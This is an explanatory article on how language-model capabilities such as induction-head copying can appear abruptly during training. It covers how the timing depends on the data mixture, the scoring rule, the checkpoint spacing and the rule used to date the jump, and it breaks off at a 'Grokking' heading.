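# Sudden emergence of capabilities during training and how it depends on the data mixture

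## What it means for a capability to appear suddenly

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It learns most things gradually, but on some tasks it does no better than guessing for a long stretch of training and then improves sharply within a short span. Researchers call this emergence, abrupt learning or a phase change. Whether and when it happens depends partly on how much of the training text exercises the ability and what else the text contains.

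Sudden emergence is a practical concern because developers test a model only occasionally during training. An ability that is absent at one test may be present at the next, and the average prediction error may not reveal the change in between. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that safety researchers should care about this because, if capabilities can form abruptly, dangerous behavior can too. The paper studied a harmless ability, copying text that has already appeared, which has become the standard reference point for jumps during training.

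### Steps, checkpoints and loss

Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is near 0 when p is near 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average loss over ordinary text is the pretraining loss, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity.

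Training lowers the loss through small changes to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. At each training step, the computer calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss on a batch of text, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, so anyone who has the file can later test the model as it was at that step.

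Much of the evidence on sudden emergence comes from the checkpoints of one model family, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). *Pythia* released models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run took 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step. Step counts are not comparable across projects because batch sizes differ. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, gives about 4 million tokens per batch for the 7-billion-weight model and 8 million for the 32-billion one, so step 1,000 of the larger model comes after roughly four times as much text as step 1,000 of a Pythia model.

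The weights are random numbers before the first training step. A number called the seed determines them, along with the run's other random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the closest this field comes to repeating an experiment.

### The data mixture

Developers assemble training text from many sources and decide how much of each to use. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the 22-source collection used to train Pythia. Measured in bytes, 18.11% of it is filtered web pages, 7.59% is code from GitHub and 1.53% is English Wikipedia. The 5.93 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 contain a much larger share of web pages, at 76.1%. They also include 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.89% code, 2.56% web pages about mathematics, and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

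A share is the fraction of training tokens that comes from the data of interest. Papers also call it the mixing ratio (r) or concentration (c). Shares add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. The same share can come from a lot of distinct text or from a smaller amount that is repeated. Wikipedia makes up 1.53% of the Pile because it appears three times in each pass through the collection, and Olmo 3 repeats about 34 billion tokens of mathematics pages roughly four and a half times to fill 152 billion tokens of training. Doubling a share may therefore change how often the material appears, how often the same passages recur, and how much of everything else is left.

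A table of data sources also doesn't give the share of text that exercises a particular ability. Repeated sequences exercise copying, for example, and they occur in code, contracts, and any novel that keeps naming its characters. Researchers have to measure that share or set it when they construct the data.

### Copying a repeated sequence

In the random token sequence K P R T K, P follows the first K, so if the pattern repeats, the next token is P. Because the tokens are random, remembered phrases don't help a model predict it. The baseline, meaning the score of a model that can't continue a repeated pattern, is therefore chance, which is about one in 50,000 for a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

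These language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a running record at each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions, and copying requires two of them. For the current position, each head selects which earlier positions to read from and adds what it reads to the current record.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each position to the one after it. The record at P now holds both "P" and "preceded by K".
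2. An induction head, in a later layer, starts from the final K and searches for a position whose record holds "preceded by K". It finds P, reads it, and raises the probability that P comes next.

A group of components that work together like this is called a circuit. This one needs two layers because where a head reads from depends on a comparison between the record at the current position and the record at the earlier one. Without the label from the previous-token head, the record at P contains nothing about K, so the search cannot match it.

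If this account is right, removing the previous-token heads should break copying even with the induction heads left in place. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that test on three models with about a billion active weights. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy on a synthetic copying test from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing eight other heads from the same layers. The result is weaker in OLMoE, a model that routes each token through only some of its weights. Accuracy there fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%. All three models scored low on this test even before any heads were removed, so the Pythia comparison provides most of the evidence.

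To find out when the circuit forms, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, a rough gauge of how much the earlier text helps the model predict what follows. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of the run, at a similar level in models of very different sizes. This jump did not occur in models with one layer. A gap of 0.15 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.2 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one, on average, and a gap of 0.4 nats means about 1.5 times as much. Heads that pass the repeated-random-token test formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump.

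The changes in individual predictions, including the mistakes, fit the explanation that the models had learned to copy from earlier text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the ability or only appear at the same time. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's record with the one before it, which supplies the "preceded by" label directly. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated much of the gain from context. They did not run this removal test on their largest models, which they measured at only about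 15 points in training, and they called that part of the evidence correlational. It is fairly certain that induction heads cause copying in small models, but less certain that they account for most of what large models gain from context.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens also varies with the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that the published figures for the point at which induction heads emerge range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. In their own runs, that point shifted with batch size and passage length.

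### Three meanings of "emergence"

A model's score on a task can be written as S(t, N, r), where t is the training step, N the number of weights and r the share of relevant data. Researchers have used "emergence" for a sudden rise in S as t, N or r increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, similarly indexes a family of models by training time, scale, data diversity or some other quantity, and treats emergence along that index as a hypothesis to test, not as an explanation.

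A jump along t happens within a single run, as in the induction window. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* recounts an older example, in which the original GPT of 2018 became able at some point in training to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) describes a more recent one, similar to the copying example. A Pythia model with 410 million weights had to finish a partly repeated string of numbers, and the probability it gave the right token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. This happened long after the early window in which induction heads usually form, which suggests that "copying" covers more than one ability and that the timing of the jump depends on the test. The companion paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*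 (2026), distinguishes such jumps from grokking, in which a model already fits its training data and only later, quite suddenly, begins to succeed on examples outside it.

A jump along N is a difference between finished models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized this sense by defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a benchmark of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (13 billion weights), while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ (68 billion weights). Each point on a curve of score against scale is a separate model, and larger models usually get more computation as well as more weights, so the curve is little evidence of what happened during any one run. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an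 ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

To find a jump along r, the share of a given kind of data in the mixture, an experimenter trains many models that differ only in that share. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained each model on 32 billion tokens. Models with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. The study also found a jump along N, the model size, when the share was held fixed. The smaller the share, the larger the model had to be before the jump occurred.

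Sudden, data-dependent emergence involves both training time t and the share r of relevant data in the mixture. Evidence about model size N matters here when it bears on t and r, for example when a model's size changes the share of that data it needs.

The two can also be hard to tell apart, because an apparent minimum share may only reflect when training stopped. Let t*(r) be the emergence point, the step at which the ability appears when the share is r, and suppose that smaller shares delay it. If every run stops at step T, runs with t*(r) below T end with the ability and the others end without it. A plot of final scores against share then shows a sharp jump, even if the delay grows smoothly as the share falls. A threshold share therefore means only the share below which the ability did not appear within the training tested.

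### What a claim has to establish

The flat stretch before a sudden rise is visible only if the checkpoints start early enough. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) traced induction heads in three models with about a billion active weights and found most of the final circuit detectable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when induction heads are already present, so the public checkpoints can't show any flat stretch that came before. Pythia's checkpoints are only slightly more useful. At its batch size, the window in which Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads forming would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and the only checkpoint in that range is at step 2,000.

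The model's ability must also rise sharply, not just its score. A pass/fail score can stay at zero while the model gradually improves, then jump once the model is good enough to pass. Researchers have disputed how many reported jumps are of this kind. The number-copying result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it measures the probability of the correct token, which can reflect partial progress.

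To show that the data caused a jump, researchers need to compare runs that differ in the data and in as little else as possible. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, with batch size and passage length fixed, and found that more repetition made the rise steeper. Copying seems to build up from material present throughout training, rather than being set off by a special batch. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly across the run, and that the heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the emergence window.

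Finally, the result has to repeat across random seeds, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Aoyama and colleagues reran six of their configurations with two more seeds each, the point in training at which the capability appeared barely changed. But in the number-copying test, Pythia models of the same size with different seeds solved the task at widely different points in training, and some had not solved it by the end. With that much variation, a single pair of runs, one with a high share of the relevant data and one with a low share, could differ by chance alone.

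## Choosing a score and dating the jump

How researchers score a model partly determines whether its curve contains a jump, and at which step. The debate about this began with comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues plotted eight tasks, across five model families, on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did far better. Some of these abilities appeared only in very large models. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did not beat chance, and Google's PaLM beat it only at 540 billion weights.

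Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that a harsh score makes the improvement look sudden. For their language-model evidence, they compared finished models of different sizes, as Wei and colleagues did, but the arithmetic applies equally to one model at successive training steps.

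### How a pass/fail score produces a jump

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of the correct token, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. An exact-match score gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model earns that point on a k-token answer with probability p^k. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives an expected value of about k(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For a ten-token answer the two scores look like this:

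| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If per-token accuracy rose at a constant rate from 0 to 1, the exact-match score would stay below 1% until accuracy reached 0.63, and would not pass 50% until accuracy reached 0.93. A small test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. A model with a true score of 0.001 would get zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves from this formula resemble the published ones.

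They checked the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer), the improvement with size looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored slightly above chance on exact match. They also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores.

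The most direct demonstration that the choice of score can create a jump came from image networks, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of abrupt jumps. Networks that compress and then reconstruct pictures made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped sharply. This doesn't show that scoring created all the published jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that some may be real.

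### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Some researchers defend the harsh scores. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that edit distance measures arithmetic poorly. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's similar view that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

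*Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model that gains an ability to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but who starts clearing a one-meter hurdle quite suddenly. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the result. Researchers often can't split such a task into parts before they have solved it, so they may predict a larger model's loss accurately and still not know which tasks it will solve. This is a good reason to use exact match to measure what a model can do in practice. But the athlete was improving all along, so the analogy also supports much of the argument that the underlying improvement is gradual.

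Continuous scores can mislead in the other direction, by showing progress where there is none. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in performance of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest). A lower score is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though both are only guessing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore treats 0.75 as the baseline and does not count a fall toward it as real improvement.

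Wei and colleagues had found something similar. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even where accuracy was flat. At least some of this smooth improvement came from larger models being less overconfident rather than from hidden progress. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the average log-probability of the wrong answers also rose, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at the size where accuracy began to rise, so the ability to tell them apart did appear fairly late.

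Other jumps remain under continuous scores. Berti and colleagues recount that the work on the loss perspective tracked how three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, performed on exam questions in English and Chinese. The jumps persisted under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including ones based on word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. The jumps in recall that Gu and colleagues found also appear in validation loss, and Pythia's jump in number copying appears in the probability of the correct token.

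These results support the claim that some jumps are real, but they don't support jumps measured only with a pass/fail score, which include many of the original examples. Even a continuous score can exaggerate a jump. Probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds of the right token rose at a constant rate from −10 to 2, its probability would stay below 5% for nearly three-fifths of the climb, then rise quickly to 88%. The loss on that token would fall steadily almost from the beginning. A flat stretch in the probability is therefore more convincing if the loss on the same token is flat too. By that standard, the validation-loss result of Gu and colleagues is the stronger evidence, although it compares finished models rather than steps within a run.

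### Rules for the emergence point

The literature has no standard definition of the point at which a capability emerges. Aoyama and colleagues list two rules from earlier work, which choose either the point where the curve is steepest or the point where it first crosses a fixed level. Their own rule fits three connected straight lines to the curve, one each for the flat stretch, the rise and the plateau, and chooses the point where the first line meets the second. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses the first step at which the correct token is the model's most probable one. Another option is the first point where the score crosses some fraction of its highest value in the same run.

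A made-up example shows how much the dates from these rules can differ. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the score is the probability of the right token. The score is 0 through step 3,000, then 0.12, 0.22, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.60 at steps 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000, and stays at 0.60 until the run ends at step 30,000. The most probable wrong token has a probability of 0.40 through step 6,000 and 0.30 at step 7,000.

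| Rule | Emergence point (step) |
|---|---|
| First knot of the three-line fit | about 3,100 |
| First checkpoint at or above 0.1 | 4,000 |
| Steepest slope (middle of the interval) | 5,500 |
| First checkpoint at or above half the run's maximum | 6,000 |
| First checkpoint where the right token ranks first | 7,000 |
| First checkpoint at or above 0.5 | 8,000 |

The dates span 4,900 steps, about 10 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size, but no rule is wrong. The first knot marks the start of the rise, the steepest slope marks its middle, and a high fixed level marks a point close to its end. The ranking rule also depends on the probabilities of the wrong tokens. If the most likely wrong token had never exceeded 0.15, the right one would have ranked first by step 5,000, even with the same curve. Comparing emergence points from two papers makes little sense unless both used the same rule on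 the same kind of score.

A single outlier can shift the emergence point under the fraction-of-maximum rule. With the fraction at 75%, the level on the invented curve is 0.45 and the emergence point is step 7,000. If one noisy checkpoint at step 20,000 scores 0.90, the level rises to 0.675. Only the outlier reaches that level, so the emergence point moves to step 20,000 even though the rise hasn't changed. The rule also gives an emergence point for a run that never learned the task, because random noise has a maximum too. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) calls for event definitions that are robust to outliers. Two simple repairs are to replace the maximum with the median of the last several checkpoints, and to require that the score stay above the level for a few checkpoints in a row.

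That outlier moves the first knot of the three-line fit by less than 100 steps. But if the run had ended on the outlier at step 20,000, the best fit would use one of its three lines to reach that last point and would put the first knot near step 9,000.

The choice of rule can also decide whether a change in the data seems to matter. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, extra repetition made the rise steeper but did not move the first knot significantly. The rank correlation was −0.64 with p = 0.12, so they may have missed a real shift. A fixed-level rule would have given a different answer. If two runs both leave zero at step 3,000, and one gains 0.12 per thousand steps while the other gains 0.06, they reach 0.3 at steps 5,500 and 8,000. The change in data would then appear to have no effect on timing under the first-knot rule but to cause a delay of 2,500 steps under the fixed-level rule.

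The date of a jump also depends on the score used to measure the ability. In one of their models, with 125 million weights, Aoyama and colleagues tracked the attention of the induction heads and the model's success at continuing repeated sequences. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures, including the average rank of the right token. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only when the right token ranks first, so it stays at zero while that token climbs from rank 50,257 to rank 2.

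### Checkpoint spacing

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can date a jump. After step 1,000, Pythia has one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* places the emergence point midway between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. The jump may have happened up to 500 steps (about a billion tokens) earlier or later. The spacing also makes the speed of the jump uncertain. If the probability is near zero at one checkpoint and 0.6 at the next, the rise may have taken nine steps or 900.

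To save computation, that work tests only about eight of the 154 checkpoints. It tests one in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the first success, and repeats. This works only if a model never loses the task once it has learned it. The researchers checked that this held for their tasks, but if an ability comes and goes, the search could find a later success and miss the first.

For abilities that form early, the first checkpoints matter most. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public model family with early enough checkpoints to study induction heads. They judged that the first checkpoint of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was likely too late, since it comes at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens. It may not be entirely too late, because 4 billion tokens falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported, and Xu found that the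 induction circuits of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE reached their final size only within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also reports that OLMo shows the same two stages as Pythia, with a precursor (an internal component that forms before the capability) visible before the capability itself. OLMo's early checkpoints can probably show the later part of the process, but they are a poor basis for dating its start.

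The same problem is worse in comparisons across model size. The largest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested is 26 times the size of the next largest.

### Axes and averages

Which of two training runs jumps first can depend on whether the horizontal axis counts steps or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on passages of 1,024 tokens with different batch sizes. With 16 passages per batch, induction heads emerged after about 3,200 steps, or 53 million tokens. With 512 passages per batch, they emerged after about 810 steps, or 426 million tokens. Larger batches therefore made them appear earlier in steps but later in tokens. Both axes are valid, so anyone claiming that a change "speeds up" emergence has to name the unit.

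Logarithmic axes change how sharp a jump looks. A score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a run is at 0.01 after 1% of the steps and 0.1 after 10%. A logarithmic step axis spaces the points at 1%, 10% and 100% evenly, so steady progress looks like a long flat stretch with a late takeoff. On the invented curve, the steepest-slope rule gives step 5,500 with ordinary steps, but on a logarithmic step axis the steepest interval is from step 7,000 to 8,000. A logarithmic vertical axis can instead flatten a real jump. Berti and colleagues raise this objection to a plot in which Schaeffer and colleagues show smooth improvement. Accuracy on that plot goes from under 10% to nearly 100% between neighboring models.

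Averaging over many test items can also hide a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that different examples of the same task become solvable at different points in training. If a hundred items each jump once, at steps spread evenly between 5,000 and 50,000, their average score rises in a nearly straight line. The study therefore dates its jumps on single examples, though a different string of text might give a different date.

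Pooling items can also create a threshold that appears in no single group. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an average over easy and hard items can hide smoother behavior within each group. For example, the average may level off once a model has mastered the easy questions and climb again when it starts to answer the hard ones correctly, so the second climb looks like a new ability.

Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of finished public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks. Performance changed gradually with model size on all twelve. This is good evidence against thresholds in benchmark averages, but it provides little evidence about single abilities in single training runs, because each benchmark's curve pools many questions and many differently trained models.

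## Finding out why the score stays flat and then rises

The leading explanation for a flat stretch followed by a jump is that some skills need several components at once and are almost useless until nearly all of them are in place. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Suppose a task takes three components, and any two are useless without the third. At first, improving any one component hardly lowers the loss, so the gradient is small, all three improve slowly, and the score stays flat. As the components near completion, progress on each one increases how much improving the others lowers the loss, so the gradient grows and the score climbs quickly.

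Components that are useful on their own can form without this delay. *The Kinetics of Training*, by the independent researcher Lei Dong, argues that real circuits form in stages for this reason. In its account, parts that are useful alone appear early and easily, and only the last step, where several parts must line up, is slow.

### Sparse parity

The cleanest example of a task without partial credit is sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, k of which matter, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. The learner sees strings and labels and has to work out which bits matter. With three relevant bits, the labels are:

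| First two relevant bits | Label if the third is 0 | Label if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains one 0 and one 1, and the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits therefore predicts the label correctly half the time, as often as a model that has found none. The parity of any other wrong set of bits also matches the label half the time, even if the set contains all three relevant bits and one extra.

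With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. The difficulty is in the search. A method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient training roughly does, needs on the order of n^k averages to find k relevant bits among n, so each extra relevant bit multiplies that number by about n. If the labels contain no errors, ordinary algebra avoids this search by treating the examples as a system of equations, but gradient training doesn't work that way.

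Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, each of 15 network designs solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. In most of the training curves, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

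Three results suggest that the networks did not find the right set by random search. In a random search some runs should get lucky early, but in a million runs none finished far ahead of the median. Runs that started from the same weights and saw different data finished at similar times, which suggests that the outcome was largely settled at the start. Widening the networks, which would add parallel guesses in a random search, stopped making them faster beyond a certain width.

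Although a wrong set of bits gives no improvement, the gradient points very weakly toward the right bits from the beginning. This is because the output of a neuron that adds up all n bits depends very slightly on many combinations of bits, including the combination of all the relevant bits except one. Raising the weight on that last bit therefore changes the average loss by a slightly different amount than raising the weight on an irrelevant bit. Barak and colleagues calculated that, for a neuron whose weights all start equal, this difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). For 51 bits with four relevant, that is about 0.003, up to a constant factor. Detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or about 130,000.

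A simplified network shows why the rise is so abrupt. It multiplies k sums together, and each sum contains exactly one relevant bit. Let v be the weight on each relevant bit, starting at 1. The push on each of these weights is the product of the other k − 1, so

dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight v doubles in the first half of the time available, reaches 10 after 90% of it and 100 after 99%. The network's answers barely improve until late in training, when v stands out against the combined weight of the irrelevant bits. Barak and colleagues proved that with three or more relevant bits, the fraction of training this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

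The weights kept changing while the score was flat. The researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and the way it grew during this period distinguished real learning from training on random labels. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits this work with introducing the term "progress measure" for a quantity that changes smoothly while the score does not.

A task without partial credit doesn't guarantee a flat stretch, though, because the shape of the curve also depends on the network. In two of the designs, both fairly wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

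### Attention patterns in Pythia

Nobody knows all the parts that a language model needs for an ordinary skill, so researchers have to look for the bottleneck by experiment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, does this for the number-copying test and three other tasks. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights and ten seeds per size, 50 runs in all. If a run's final checkpoint solved the task, they searched its earlier checkpoints for the emergence point. All twenty runs at 160 and 410 million weights learned to copy the number string, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

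To find out what had changed at the jump, the researchers ran the first checkpoint that solved the task and the one before it on the same text. In the earlier model, they replaced only one head's attention pattern (how much it reads from each position) with the pattern from the later model, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head, then discarded heads that had only started to attend more to the first token, which is common in transformers and hard to interpret. From the remaining heads, they took the 16 with the largest effects and copied their patterns into the earlier model all at once.

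This recovered most of the jump. Two of the heads had changed from reading almost evenly across the text to showing recognizable previous-token and copying patterns. Baherwani's summary of the work, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, says that those two heads alone recover most of the jump. The paper gives more weight to the further rise in probability from copying more heads, and concludes that the skill is spread over many of them.

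The experiment is good evidence that attention was the last thing the model needed to learn for the task, but weaker evidence about the rest of the flat stretch. The two checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, so everything else the task needs was probably in place by the earlier one, but it could have been there for 500 steps or 50,000. Copying the patterns into much older checkpoints would help show how long. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same text also guarantees some improvement, though not one this large.

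The other three tasks gave similar results:

- In in-context repetition, the model has to finish a word that appeared earlier, such as "attention" after "atten". Even small models learned this early in training.
- In pattern completion, the model continues a numbered list. Larger models learned it sooner from the same data.
- In indirect object identification, the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Before the jump, one head read mostly from the wrong name, "John", and afterwards it read mostly from "Mary". Most seeds at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) never learned this task.

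Models learn to solve different examples of number copying at different times, so Baherwani and colleagues also asked whether those examples rely on the same heads. In the 410-million-weight models, two examples shared about 6 of their 16 top heads on average, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. The overlap varied by seed, from 10 shared heads in one to 2 in another, which is barely above chance. The researchers speculate that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training but learn to apply that skill to different texts at different times.

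If skills arrive in separate jumps like these, averaging over many skills would also explain why the pretraining loss falls smoothly.

### Where to look, and what to compute

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model's with, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that have one.

The first, the linear map task, combines 16 sparse parity problems. The model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. Each output bit has its own set of three, fixed throughout training. The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads fell in a series of sudden drops, and tracking each output bit separately showed that each drop came from the model learning one bit. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly across positions to attending, between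 them, to the right positions for that bit.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. The flat stretches disappeared, and the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits per output instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus finished in under 1,000. This is much stronger evidence than the Pythia experiment because the intervention changes the whole run, not just a late checkpoint. In this task, the model spends the flat stretch learning which positions to attend to, and computing the parity afterwards is comparatively easy.

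With 16-bit rows, the task was hardest when about half the bits were relevant, and easier when the relevant set was very small or very large. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* explains this by the number of possible sets, which is largest at one half. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3. This fits the idea that training is a search, but the number of sets can't fully explain the difficulty. With 32-bit rows, the models almost always failed unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. Yet there are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, fewer than the 560 in the 16-bit version that a model did learn. A longer row seems to make the search harder even when there are fewer sets to search.

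The second task, based on cellular automata, tests this directly. A cellular automaton is a row of colored cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. The model sees 16 successive rows and has to work out which of 256 rules produced them. It always needs the same simple attention pattern, looking at three neighboring cells in the previous row, so a longer row only adds more cells around the ones that matter. Longer rows made the flat period longer, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the flat period lasted about 100 steps whatever the row length. Adding more rules or colors mostly didn't change the length of the flat period, even though it made the task harder to finish.

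More heads helped on both tasks, up to a point. At a fixed total width, a model with 128 tiny heads still learned the linear map quickly, but it was slow on the automata, where each head also has to carry information about the rule. The summary compares heads to lottery tickets, each with its own chance of landing on the right pattern. This may explain why larger Pythia models, which have more heads, learn sooner. But adding layers can hurt. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the linear map within 10,000 steps, while one layer was enough. MLP-Mixer, an older design that replaces attention with a learned mixing of fixed positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata.

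Baherwani and colleagues also tried to shorten the wait by training on artificial data first. They trained models with 160 million weights briefly on either nested-bracket sequences or cellular automata, then on 10 billion tokens of web text. In-context repetition tended to appear earlier than in models that began with web text, even after counting the extra tokens. Pattern completion did not consistently benefit, and number copying had not appeared in any model by the end of training. The researchers treat the result as preliminary because they used only four seeds and the runs varied so much.

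The Pythia results cover only models with under a billion weights and fairly basic skills. The artificial tasks are also limited because the right positions are the same in every example or at a fixed distance. An induction head has to find its target from the content of the text, so these tasks may not capture what makes it harder or easier to learn. Dong also disputes the word "random" in the title, citing forecasts made from a precursor.

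### Grokking

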